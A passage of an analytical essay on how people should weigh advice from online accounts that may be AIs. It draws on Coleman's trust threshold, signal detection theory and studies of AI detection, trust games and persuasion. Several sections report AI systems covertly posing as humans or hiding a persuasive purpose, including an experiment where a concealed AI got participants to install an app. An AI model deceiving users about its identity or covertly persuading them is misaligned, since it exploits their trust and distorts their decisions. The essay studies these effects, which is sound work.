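The tenant needs more than a trust level of 0.80 to decide what to do. The sociologist James Coleman's essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, from the early 1980s, compares placing trust to placing a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract. He had to weigh what the bank could gain,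 what it could lose, and how likely the shipowner was to repay.

Suppose the trusted person proves trustworthy with probability P, and the truster gains G if so and loses L otherwise. The truster gains on average if P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L. Coleman writes this condition as P/(1 − P) > L/G, which means P must exceed a threshold of L/(G + L).

Say the tenant's deposit is $1,000, and the landlord offers to return $750 if the tenant drops the matter. Dan_h says that the landlord must return all of it. If the tenant holds out, they get $250 more than the offer if Dan_h is right and lose the $750 if he is wrong. The threshold is 750/1,000, or 0.75, and the tenant's trust is 0.80, so holding out is the better bet. If the landlord offers $850 instead, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the tenant should take the money.

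The tenant should treat the same advice from any other account in the same way. At a threshold of 0.75 the tenant follows everybody, including the AIs, but at 0.85 the tenant follows nobody, not even the people whose advice would be good enough to follow if the tenant could recognise them. The tenant's beliefs are the same in both cases. Researchers who find that people ignore all online advice on some question therefore cannot conclude that those people have become more cynical, because the stakes may be higher instead.

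The rule works only if trust is calibrated for the decisions at hand. Höltgen proves that a person who always picks the option with the higher expected value will actually come out ahead in total, provided the predictions are calibrated within each group of outcomes that matter equally to that person. A forum-wide average may not meet this condition. Companies have more reason to run AIs where there is money to be made, so perhaps half of the accounts that answer questions about deposits are AIs, even though AIs make up only a fifth of the forum. Trust in those answers should then be 0.65. A tenant who used the forum-wide 0.80 would turn down the $750 and lose $100 on average.

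### What a weak cue is worth

The tenant might also use a cue, such as an oddly polished style, that appears in 60% of AI accounts and 40% of human ones. Of 100 accounts, the tenant would flag 12 of the 20 AIs and 32 of the 80 people. So 73% of the flagged accounts would belong to people, even though the cue is more common among AIs, because people hold four times as many accounts.

If the cue is related to accuracy only through the source, trust should fall to 0.76 for flagged accounts and rise to 0.83 for the rest. The tenant would still follow everyone if the threshold were 0.75 and no one if it were 0.85, so noticing the cue makes no difference in either case. If the landlord offered $800, the tenant could use the cue to follow only the unflagged accounts. This would be worth $16 on average, compared with $80 for knowing the source for certain.

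Real suspicions can be weaker evidence than this invented cue. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks in text-chat groups of three, without being told that some teammates were AIs. Afterwards, they judged 31.7% of the AIs and 27.6% of the people to be AI. If suspicions on the invented forum were this inaccurate, people would make up 78% of the suspected accounts, compared with 80% of all accounts, and trust in a suspected account would fall from 0.80 to 0.79. A rational listener who knew how inaccurate the suspicions were would give them almost no weight.

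Like the readers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants relied on poor cues, judging teammates by how fast, fluent or scripted their replies seemed. The chats contained much better evidence, since a computer model could classify the teammates very accurately from how they wrote and how quickly they answered.

Software that detects AI writing has the same problem with rare targets, even when it is far more accurate than people. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are by AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 written by people, so only 16% of the flagged essays are by AI. If half the essays are by AI, 95% of the flagged ones are. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, so a teacher can't use them alone to judge how likely a flagged student is to have cheated.

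An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure dropped to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human. The detectors are old by now, but a flag still means much less for a group that a cue often flags by mistake. A listener who applies the average error rate to everyone will treat that group unfairly.

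Even a perfect method would make some errors if people and AIs sometimes write the same text, because that text can't show which of them wrote it. According to Schnell, when both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and AIs write every text with the same probability and 1 if they never write the same one. For a listener who sees only the invented cue, TV is 0.2, so the best possible guess is wrong 40% of the time. A listener can do better only with different evidence, for example by asking a question or checking a credential.

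### The value of knowing who is speaking

The tenant should be willing to pay up to $70 to learn whether an account is a person or an AI when the offer is $750, and up to $40 when it is $850. With $750 on offer, following everyone brings in $50 more on average than accepting the offer, and following only people brings in $120 more. With $850 on offer, a tenant who can't tell people from AIs accepts the offer, but following only people would bring in $40 more on average. If G and L add up to 1 instead of $1,000, the $70 and $40 become 0.07 and 0.04.

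Knowing the source lets the tenant avoid bad advice from AIs at the lower offer and use good advice from people again at the higher one. This knowledge is worth most at an offer of $800, where the threshold equals the tenant's trust. It is worth nothing above $900, where even a person's advice is too risky, or below $400, where even an AI's is good enough. This agrees with Coleman's remark that people look for information to move their estimate as far as possible from the point where the decision could go either way.

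The next table uses the $750 offer again but varies the share of AIs. It gives the average gain over taking the offer when the listener has advice from an unknown account and when the advice is from a verified person.

| Share of AIs | Average trust | Unknown account | Verified person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| 30% | 0.75 | $0 | $150 | $150 |
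| 50% | 0.65 | $0 | $150 | $150 |

As AIs become more common, average trust falls, which gives the tenant more reason to seek out verified people and can raise demand for verified sources. This incentive stops growing when AIs reach 30% of accounts, because the tenant then gives up on unknown accounts altogether. Paying to check accounts one by one, however, becomes less worthwhile beyond 30%, because more of the checks turn up an AI.

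Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for news in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. Their model assumes that AI makes every outlet's reports less accurate, but that trustworthy outlets can undo part of the damage. Readers then trust even a good newspaper less than before, but may want it more because the alternatives have deteriorated faster. They tested the model with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

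A verifier can be a private firm or person as well as an official body. In Coleman's story, the Amsterdam bank paid the shipyard on behalf of a shipowner it would not have trusted directly, because it trusted Hambros. Hambros knew more about the shipowner and would owe the bank the money if he failed to pay. Coleman calls this role a guarantor and distinguishes it from an adviser, who risks only a reputation for good judgement. A regular on the forum who says that dan_h is a real person would be an adviser.

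Without verification, listeners trust reliable people less because other speakers are unreliable. On the invented forum, reliable people deserve a trust of 0.90 but get 0.80, so a listener who requires more than 0.80 ignores them. The closest real evidence comes from online hiring, where a carefully tailored application used to be a sign of a good worker. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the job platform Freelancer.com after it gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters with AI. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to work histories, which an applicant can't generate with a prompt.

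*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire fewer of the more able workers and more of the less able ones. Able workers could not easily make up for this with their other visible characteristics, because ability varies much more within groups of people who look alike on paper than between those groups. The estimate comes from a model of the market, so it depends on how well that model describes employers. The paper concerns people who use AI, not AIs that pose as people, but the employer faces the same difficulty as the tenant.

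Reliable people may also leave if nobody rewards them. In the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", sellers of good used cars leave because buyers can't spot the bad cars and so pay only an average price. If half the people left the invented forum and all the AIs stayed, average trust would fall to 0.73. A tenant with a threshold of 0.75 would then stop following anyone, although no account had become less accurate. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) recreates such a market in an experiment where users choose between AI systems of hidden quality. It concludes that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices if it reliably marks the bad systems.

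### Sensitivity and response bias

So far the tenant has judged claims only by their source, but people also judge what a claim says. Two rates describe the result: the share of true claims that a listener accepts and the share of false claims that they accept. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) proposes nearly the same two rates for lawyers who use AI, namely how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

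In a second invented example, the tenant at first accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After a news story about bots, the tenant accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The tenant now believes half as many false claims, but the share of true claims accepted has also fallen by 20 percentage points.

Signal detection theory separates the two things that could have changed. It assumes that each claim gives the listener some impression of truth, that true claims make a stronger impression on average, and that the listener accepts every claim above a certain cut-off. The function z translates a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. Sensitivity and response bias are then:

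- d' = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)
- c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

Before the news story, d' is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and c is −0.29, which means a readiness to accept. Afterwards, d' is still 1.09 but c is +0.29, which means a readiness to reject. Levine describes this pattern in suspicious people who try to detect lies.

Whether the change was a mistake depends on the stakes. If 80 of every 100 claims are true, the tenant now accepts 4 fewer false claims but also 16 fewer true ones. The change helps only if believing a false claim does more than four times as much harm as believing a true one does good, which corresponds to a threshold above 0.80. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) illustrate the general principle with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning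 and decides whether to cycle or drive. The best cut-off depends on how often it rains and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They also note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their cut-off when the payoffs change, so real listeners may be slower than the tenant to switch between following everyone and following no one.

This distinction has changed how researchers judge Bad News, a well-known online game meant to counter misinformation by having players produce fake news and so learn its tricks. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of all the available data. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. This would look like a success in a study that measured only how much fake news people rejected.

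Both qualities can vary together. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, an analysis of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, found that those with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false and more inclined to call news false, but that people more readily accepted familiar headlines. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) add in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* that one person can have several cut-offs, because people accept claims that suit their politics more easily than claims that don't. A single value of c for the tenant could therefore hide great trust in accounts that criticise landlords and great suspicion of those that defend them.

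The same measures apply to telling people from AIs, which is a separate skill from telling true claims from false ones. The invented cue that flags 60% of AIs and 40% of people has a d' of 0.51, while participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues had a d' of 0.12, which is not reliably different from zero. Someone who can't spot an AI can still be good at spotting a false claim about tenancy law. But knowing the source would also help in judging truth. On the first invented forum, a tenant who believed every person and no AI would accept 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a d' of 1.53, without considering their content.

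### If AIs are as reliable as people

These conclusions assume that the forum's AIs are less accurate than its people, and AI authorship is a reason for doubt only if that is true. If the AIs were also right 90% of the time, the tenant should trust everyone at 0.90, and finding out who was an AI would not help at any threshold. If the AIs were right 95% of the time, a sign of AI authorship should make the tenant trust a claim more.

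Some philosophers would say that the tenant can't, strictly speaking, trust an AI. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate, and that many accounts treat trust, unlike reliance, as something between persons. Bell presumes that current AIs lack such intentions but recommends reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers when that helps to answer a question. That is enough for the arithmetic here, which uses only how often a speaker's claims are true.

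Even if humans and AIs were equally accurate, listeners would still have some reasons to care who is speaking. A company that earns a fee on every claim may run an AI that is right 90% of the time but whose mistakes nearly all encourage tenants with hopeless cases. Its overall accuracy would then be a poor guide for those tenants. A human employee of the company could have the same slant, so a tenant needs to know the speaker's motive more than whether the speaker is human.

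Agreement between accounts also means less if one operator controls them. Suppose the tenant has a yes-or-no question and no idea of the answer. If two people who are each right 90% of the time answer independently and agree, the chance that they are right is almost 99%. If both accounts pass on the output of a single AI with the same accuracy, the chance stays at 90%, however many accounts join in.

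Accountability lowers the level of trust a listener needs before acting on advice. A tenant who could lose $850 should not follow an account trusted at 0.80, because the threshold is 0.85. If someone promised to refund half of any loss, the possible loss would fall to $425 and the threshold to 0.74. The tenant could then act on the same advice without believing it any more than before. A company that openly runs an AI could offer such a refund, but an anonymous former tenant does not.

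## How people treat a partner who may be an AI

When nothing suggests that AI was involved, people judge a message as though a person wrote it, even if they regularly use AI to write their own. Reminding them that AI may be involved makes them somewhat more cautious. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this caution also affects how people behave when they can win or lose money.

### Judging the sender of an email

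In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, Alex was a friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project, a stranger applying for a job as a nanny, or a stranger applying for a job as a data analyst. ChatGPT had written all four emails, and everyone in a scenario read the same one. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness.

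The groups differed only in what they knew about how the email was written. One group learned that Alex had written every word, and another that Alex had used a chatbot to generate the whole text and sent it unedited. A third group learned that either was possible. The fourth group received no information about how the email was written, and its instructions didn't mention AI. The table shows each group's average rating of Alex, with 0 as the average for all participants.

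| What participants knew | Rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants liked Alex much less when they knew that a chatbot had written the email. One of them called Alex "lazy and insincere", while people who thought Alex had written the same kind of message tended to find it warm or professional. But participants who were told nothing about the source liked Alex about as much as those who knew that a person had written the email, and the small difference between these two groups was well within chance.

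Inexperience with AI does not explain why participants did not suspect its use. About 46% of them had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. In The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments, with more than 1,300 people in total, in which those who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical than those who never did. Frequent users were slightly more forgiving when they knew that a sender had used AI, but otherwise they too assumed that a person had written the text. Truth-default theory would explain this by the lack of a trigger for suspicion, since nothing in the email suggested that AI might have written it.

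The group that knew either a person or an AI could have written the email made a judgment close to the tenant's calculation on the mixed forum. Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader averages the impressions of AI and human writing, weighted by how likely each source seems. If p is the probability of AI, the rating should be p × (−0.94) + (1 − p) × 0.39. The group's rating of 0.13 implies that p is about 19%. The same calculation gives a probability of roughly zero for the group with no information.

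Zhu and Molnar consider even the 19% too low, given how many people use AI to write. But many participants used chatbots for messages only occasionally, on an average of 2.25 days out of 14 (16%), and some of that use was only editing. A 19% probability that a chatbot wrote a whole email may therefore have been about right at the end of 2024. If so, people can make a sensible allowance for AI when someone reminds them of it, but they lack that reminder in daily life.

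The experiment is a limited guide to the tenant's situation for two reasons. Alex was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by being too generous. And they were judging the character of a person who may have used AI, while the tenant has to decide whether to act on advice from an account that may have no person behind it.

### Games in which others may use AI

Economists study trust with games in which the real money each player earns depends on what others do. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues, in which ChatGPT made the decisions for one of the players in several two-player games. Players who knew that AI was deciding for their partner behaved less fairly, trusted less, were less trustworthy, and cooperated and coordinated less. Players who did not know whether they faced a person or an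 AI showed no such decline.

Atella-Suri and Kube's own experiment, run at the University of Bonn in April 2026, had a different result. People made all the decisions, but some might have asked an AI for advice. The main comparison was between two sets of about 80 participants, none of whom were allowed to use AI. One set learned that the ban applied to everyone in their group of four, and the other learned that it did not apply to everyone.

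In the first game, a test of cooperation, each player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common account. A token was worth one coin to a player who kept it, while a contributed token earned 0.4 coins for each of the four group members, including the contributor, or 1.6 coins in total. Players contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a drop of 22%.

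The second game tested coordination. Players in groups of four each divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid one coin an hour, and a joint project, which paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour the lowest contributor put in. All four did best if everyone put 20 hours into the joint project, but anyone who put in more than the lowest contributor wasted the extra hours. Effort on the joint project fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.40, when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to rise, because an AI could point out that full effort benefits everyone.

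The players' stated beliefs help explain the fall in effort. Those whose partners might use AI expected the others to put in less, 9.41 hours instead of 11.38, which gave them a reason to put in less themselves. In the cooperation game, however, they expected others to contribute nearly as much as players in the other set did (7.28 tokens against 7.79). But they thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, 6.61 tokens instead of 8.64, and they felt less close to group members who might use AI. They seem to have felt less obliged to contribute, but not much more afraid that others would exploit them.

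Some caution was justified, depending on which AI the others used. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice 100 times each. In the cooperation game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the coordination game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times and Gemini recommended full effort 95 times. If even one group member had followed ChatGPT's usual advice, the joint project would have been worthless for all four.

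### Why uncertainty mattered in one study and not the other

The two studies created different kinds of uncertainty. Dvorak's players did not know whether a person or an AI was making the decision. In the Bonn study, a person always made the decision but might have asked an AI how to earn the most. Players may have seen asking for this advice as a sign that their partner was calculating. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which players without AI help saw partners who had it as more competitive and less warm. But overall cooperation in that experiment did not change significantly, so people can see a partner this way and still cooperate.

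The Bonn rules were also unequal. Players could not use AI but others perhaps could, which may have seemed unfair or made them feel outmatched. In the main comparison, the only players told that others might use AI were banned from using it themselves, so the comparison can't separate resentment of the rule from distrust of AI. Shen and colleagues also gave AI to only one side, so unequal access alone does not always reduce cooperation.

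The number of partners may matter more, because in the coordination game one badly advised partner is enough to spoil the result. If a player thinks there is a 20% chance that any given partner uses AI, the chance that at least one of three partners does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% in a two-person game.

The studies may also disagree less than they appear to. If Dvorak's uncertain players thought AI about as likely as Zhu and Molnar's readers did, their behaviour should have changed only a fifth as much as it did when they knew about the AI. An experiment can easily miss an effect that small. The Bonn results only narrowly reached statistical significance, with about 80 people on each side, and a repetition might find smaller differences. Together, the studies are good evidence that people treat a known AI worse than a person, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty alone makes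 them less cooperative.

### Learning from partners of unknown kind

Players in these games made their choices without seeing the results of earlier choices, whereas people on a forum or marketplace deal with one stranger after another and can learn from the results. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this kind of learning, with 975 participants.

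In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could send both one question, such as how many points they would give back, and read their replies. The selector then kept the points or invested them in one candidate. Invested points tripled to 30, and the candidate decided how many to return. The selector gained if the candidate returned more than 10. Selectors also said how much they expected each candidate to return, so the researchers could measure trust in people and in bots separately.

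Players were anonymous, and selectors met a new combination of candidates in every round, so they could learn what candidates were generally like but could not build trust in a particular one. In groups made up only of people, selectors' expectations were fairly accurate. They expected 12.8 points, and candidates returned 12.3 on average. Selectors believed candidates' promises at first, then noticed that people often returned less than they had promised and adjusted their expectations.

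In mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues gave them the rules and a made-up personality but no advice on how to play. The bots were generous and usually kept their promises. In the first experiment, nobody told the players about the bots. The table shows the results for those groups.

| Candidate | Points returned | Points expected | Chosen in |
|---|---|---|---|
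| Person | 11.4 | 12.8 | 45% of rounds |
| Bot | 19.1 | 13.7 | 41% of rounds |

Selectors could have earned more by choosing bots whenever possible, and they could have recognised the bots by their longer replies, which averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people. Someone who always chose the candidate with the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Even in the second half of the game, after seeing many results, selectors picked a bot in only 63% of those rounds.

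Jiang and colleagues explain the failure with a standard model of learning. After each result, a person changes their expectation by a fraction of the surprise:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (points returned − old expectation)

That fraction is the learning rate, α. Suppose a selector expects 13 points from everyone, a bot returns 19, and α is 0.2. The selector should then expect 14.2 points from bots and still 13 from people. But a selector who does not know that the generous candidate was a bot will expect more from people as well. When a person later returns 11 points, the selector will expect less from bots too. The model fitted the selectors' reported expectations best when it allowed for this kind of spillover, with selectors crediting people for the bots' generosity and blaming bots for people's broken promises.

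As a result, selectors trusted bots and humans almost equally, and they expected too little from candidates overall. Because half the candidates were bots, the average return was about 15.2 points. A selector who couldn't tell bots from humans should have expected that amount from everyone, but selectors expected only about 13.2 on average. They still earned more than selectors in all-human groups, because they often invested in a generous bot without knowing it. If the bots had been selfish, the same kind of learning would presumably have cost selectors money and given honest people a worse reputation than they deserved.

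A general suspicion that bots were present did not help players identify them. When Jiang and colleagues asked at the end, 83% of players in the mixed groups thought that at least one other player had been a bot, but so did 55% in groups without bots. In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone in advance that some candidates could be bots. When candidates were unlabeled, selectors still chose people and bots about equally often.

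### What changed when the bots had labels

Half the groups in the second experiment saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a person or a bot. This put bots at a disadvantage in the first two rounds, when selectors chose people 53% of the time and bots 36%, even though they did not expect bots to return less. They seem to have preferred dealing with people, and they gave up points to do so.

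The preference reversed with experience. In the second half of the ten rounds, selectors chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The icon let them track bots and people separately, and they learned that bots kept their promises while people returned less than they had said they would. They still underestimated the bots, but by less than selectors without labels did.

The third experiment extended the game to 18 rounds. With labels, selectors again moved from people to bots. Without labels, they also came to choose people less often than bots, but many responded by keeping their points. Selectors whose expectations had been less accurate were more likely to stop investing. This is a small step towards blanket distrust, even though half the candidates were still very generous. The equivalent on the tenant's forum would be to stop following anyone's advice after a series of results that made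 no sense.

People who competed with labelled bots didn't become more generous to win selectors back. In the second experiment they returned less in later rounds, which made up for being chosen less often. Over 18 rounds, returning less no longer made up the difference, and their earnings fell. A single candidate could do little about this, because selectors judged people as a group and would have credited the whole group for one person's generosity.

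These results are encouraging about labels, but the conditions were favourable. Every label was accurate, and selectors saw within minutes how many points each candidate had been willing to return. The tenant might wait weeks to find out whether dan_h was right about the deposit, and might never learn whether the people who gave different advice would have helped more. The bots were also generous by default, and an AI built to sell a deposit-claims service might not be.

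### How much an unsuspected persuader can achieve

An AI with an agenda can exploit trust that the generous bots did not. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders discussed here so far, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell these people whether their partner was a person or an AI, or ask which they thought it was.

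In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

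Some participants may well have guessed that their partner was an AI. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs write replies of human length at human speed. These AIs seemed more humanlike to participants but were 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply (about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version) and did not come from passing for human.

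In live chat, a company behind an account like dan_h therefore has to choose between looking human and being as persuasive as possible. On a forum it may be able to do both, because nobody expects an instant reply. Even the slowed AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, whom no company could afford to put on every housing forum.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the partner had "lied or made things up", and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This suggests that people in a fast conversation can barely tell false claims from true ones, whoever is making them. The tenant therefore probably can't make up for not knowing the source by checking the content, unless they leave the conversation and look things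 up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The bonus was small, and people might be more careful with a larger one.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither group of fundraising chats detectably affected a new decision to donate. A single conversation with an unidentified AI can therefore have a much larger effect on what someone does that day than on their beliefs the following year.

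Repeated contact might produce a more lasting change, but an eight-week experiment found little sign of it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. Participants knew they were using an AI, but the experiment concealed its purpose. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and one group of them then had a single conversation that was openly meant to persuade.

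Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own results, since few people outside a paid study would spend a quarter of an hour being persuaded by a stranger.

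This reassurance applies best to subjects people seldom raise. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets may see few arguments about economic policy in eight weeks. But the tenant brought up the deposit and wants as much information as dan_h will give. The closest evidence for this situation is still the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which the AI hid its purpose and the fact that it was an AI, and nearly half the participants installed the app it recommended.

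## When people suspect other people of being AI

People also mistake humans for AI. On the tenant's forum, the tenant might dismiss a real former tenant's careful, well-organised reply as a bot's. Such mistakes are hard to count because most people who doubt a stranger stop reading. The best evidence comes from experiments in which humans wrote every text, and from a helpline with only human counsellors.

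### The Replicant Effect

Three experiments from before ChatGPT show one condition under which this distrust appears. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb. Participants read ten short profiles and rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean home, care about their needs and treat them honestly. People had written all the profiles, but some participants first watched a video of an invented AI system that supposedly generated them.

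In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written every profile and another believed the AI had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

In the second, participants learned that some of the profiles came from the AI, but not which ones. Before rating each host, they guessed the source on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For profiles that had seemed trustworthy to readers in an earlier study, the predicted rating was 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI. For profiles that had seemed untrustworthy, it was 0.8 points lower. This doesn't prove that suspicion causes distrust, since a reader who dislikes a profile may be quicker to attribute it to AI.

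The third experiment dealt with that problem. Jakesch and colleagues chose 30 new profiles of average trustworthiness. Earlier readers had found half of them AI-like and half human-like. The researchers then randomly assigned 208 participants to four groups. The table shows the average ratings.

| What participants believed or did | AI-like profiles | Human-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 71.1 | 69.3 |
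| Mixed sources, no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Mixed sources, with labels | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Mixed sources, guessed each source first | 66.2 | 69.4 |

AI-like profiles did slightly better than the others when participants thought people had written everything, but worse in all three mixed groups. The change was smallest in the group without labels or guessing, where it was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

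Jakesch and colleagues called this distrust the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner* that pass for human. Readers distrust people they suspect of using AI text, but only when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI texts. Uncertainty about the source can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when labels identified the source. A more likely explanation is that readers use the source to judge a host's character when it differs between hosts, but it doesn't help them compare hosts when it is the same for all of them. One participant found AI-written profiles in a mixed set "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

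Average trust across both kinds of profile hardly changed. It was 70.2 in the group that believed everything was human and 70.9 in the mixed group without labels, even though the mixed group trusted hosts with AI-like profiles less relative to the others. Nothing suggests that these hosts were less reliable, so the change did not make participants better at judging whom to trust.

A larger experiment used video to test the effect of mixing altered and unaltered clips. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people six clips each of speakers telling true or invented stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. Some participants saw only one kind of clip, while others saw two of each.

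Viewers who saw only speakers with avatars gave them a trust score of 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, while viewers who saw only unaltered speakers gave them 0.510. When viewers saw both kinds of speaker, avatar users scored 0.419 and unaltered speakers 0.499. Mixing them therefore roughly tripled the gap in trust, although, unlike in 2019, avatar users scored slightly lower even without mixing. Viewers trusted unaltered speakers about equally in both settings, so the distrust did not spread to people who weren't using AI.

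Half the stories were true, and viewers believed between 58% and 62% of all the stories whatever the clip looked like. Their accuracy in detecting lies did not change measurably, though the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. In signal detection terms, neither sensitivity nor response bias changed. Viewers did become less confident in their judgements, and they rated the speakers as less trustworthy. A fall in trustworthiness ratings is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped believing what they hear.

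### Suspicion on a crisis helpline

Participants in these experiments thought about AI because the researchers had brought it up or because they could see an avatar. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicion that arose in ordinary use. They analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's emergency helpline in India, where trained human counsellors answered without AI assistance. Using a language model, they found 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected the use of AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

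These figures include only clients who expressed their doubts, so suspicion was probably more common than they show. Part of the rise may have come from clients becoming more willing to ask.

About 69% of the suspicions arose in the first half of the conversation. The most common trigger was a question the counsellor hadn't answered directly (231 cases), followed by repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and slow replies (110). Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors may have been handling several chats at once or following standard scripts for safety checks. Slowness is an especially poor sign of AI, since chatbots usually answer within seconds.

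Most of the suspicious clients asked whether they were talking to a human or an AI without saying which they would prefer. Of those who gave a preference, 250 wanted a human and two wanted an AI. One client wrote, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". Suspicious clients were more likely to be male (39%, compared with 29% of all clients) and more likely to be aged 18 to 24 (61%, compared with 53%), although the helpline lacked these details for most of its clients.

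Research on phone calls helps explain why ordinary lapses can look mechanical. Neuroscience News' *AI's Human-Like Features Impact Trust in Conversations* summarises *Suspicious Minds*, a paper by Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall of the University of Gothenburg. They studied YouTube recordings of three kinds of call and viewers' comments on them. In the first, a robot phoned a person to book a hair appointment. In the second, a person made the same kind of call. In the third, telemarketers unknowingly talked to a system that played recorded phrases.

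Ivarsson and Lindwall write that people in a conversation analyse what kind of speaker they are talking to and, at the same time, how each remark follows from the last. A would-be scammer who reached the recorded system, which had an old man's voice, patiently put up with its repetitive stories, apparently because he blamed the confusion on age. Suspicion can reverse this reasoning. The researchers found that even in calls between two humans, people took some behaviour as a sign that one of the speakers was a robot. The researchers compare the suspicious listener to a jealous partner who keeps searching for evidence of deception.

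A human counsellor on the helpline who asks twice whether a client is safe is being thorough, but an AI that does the same may be stuck in a loop. A client who can't tell which one is asking can't tell what the repeated question means. In Ivarsson and Lindwall's account, this is how suspicion disrupts shared understanding. They closely read selected calls, so their evidence can show how this happens but not how often.

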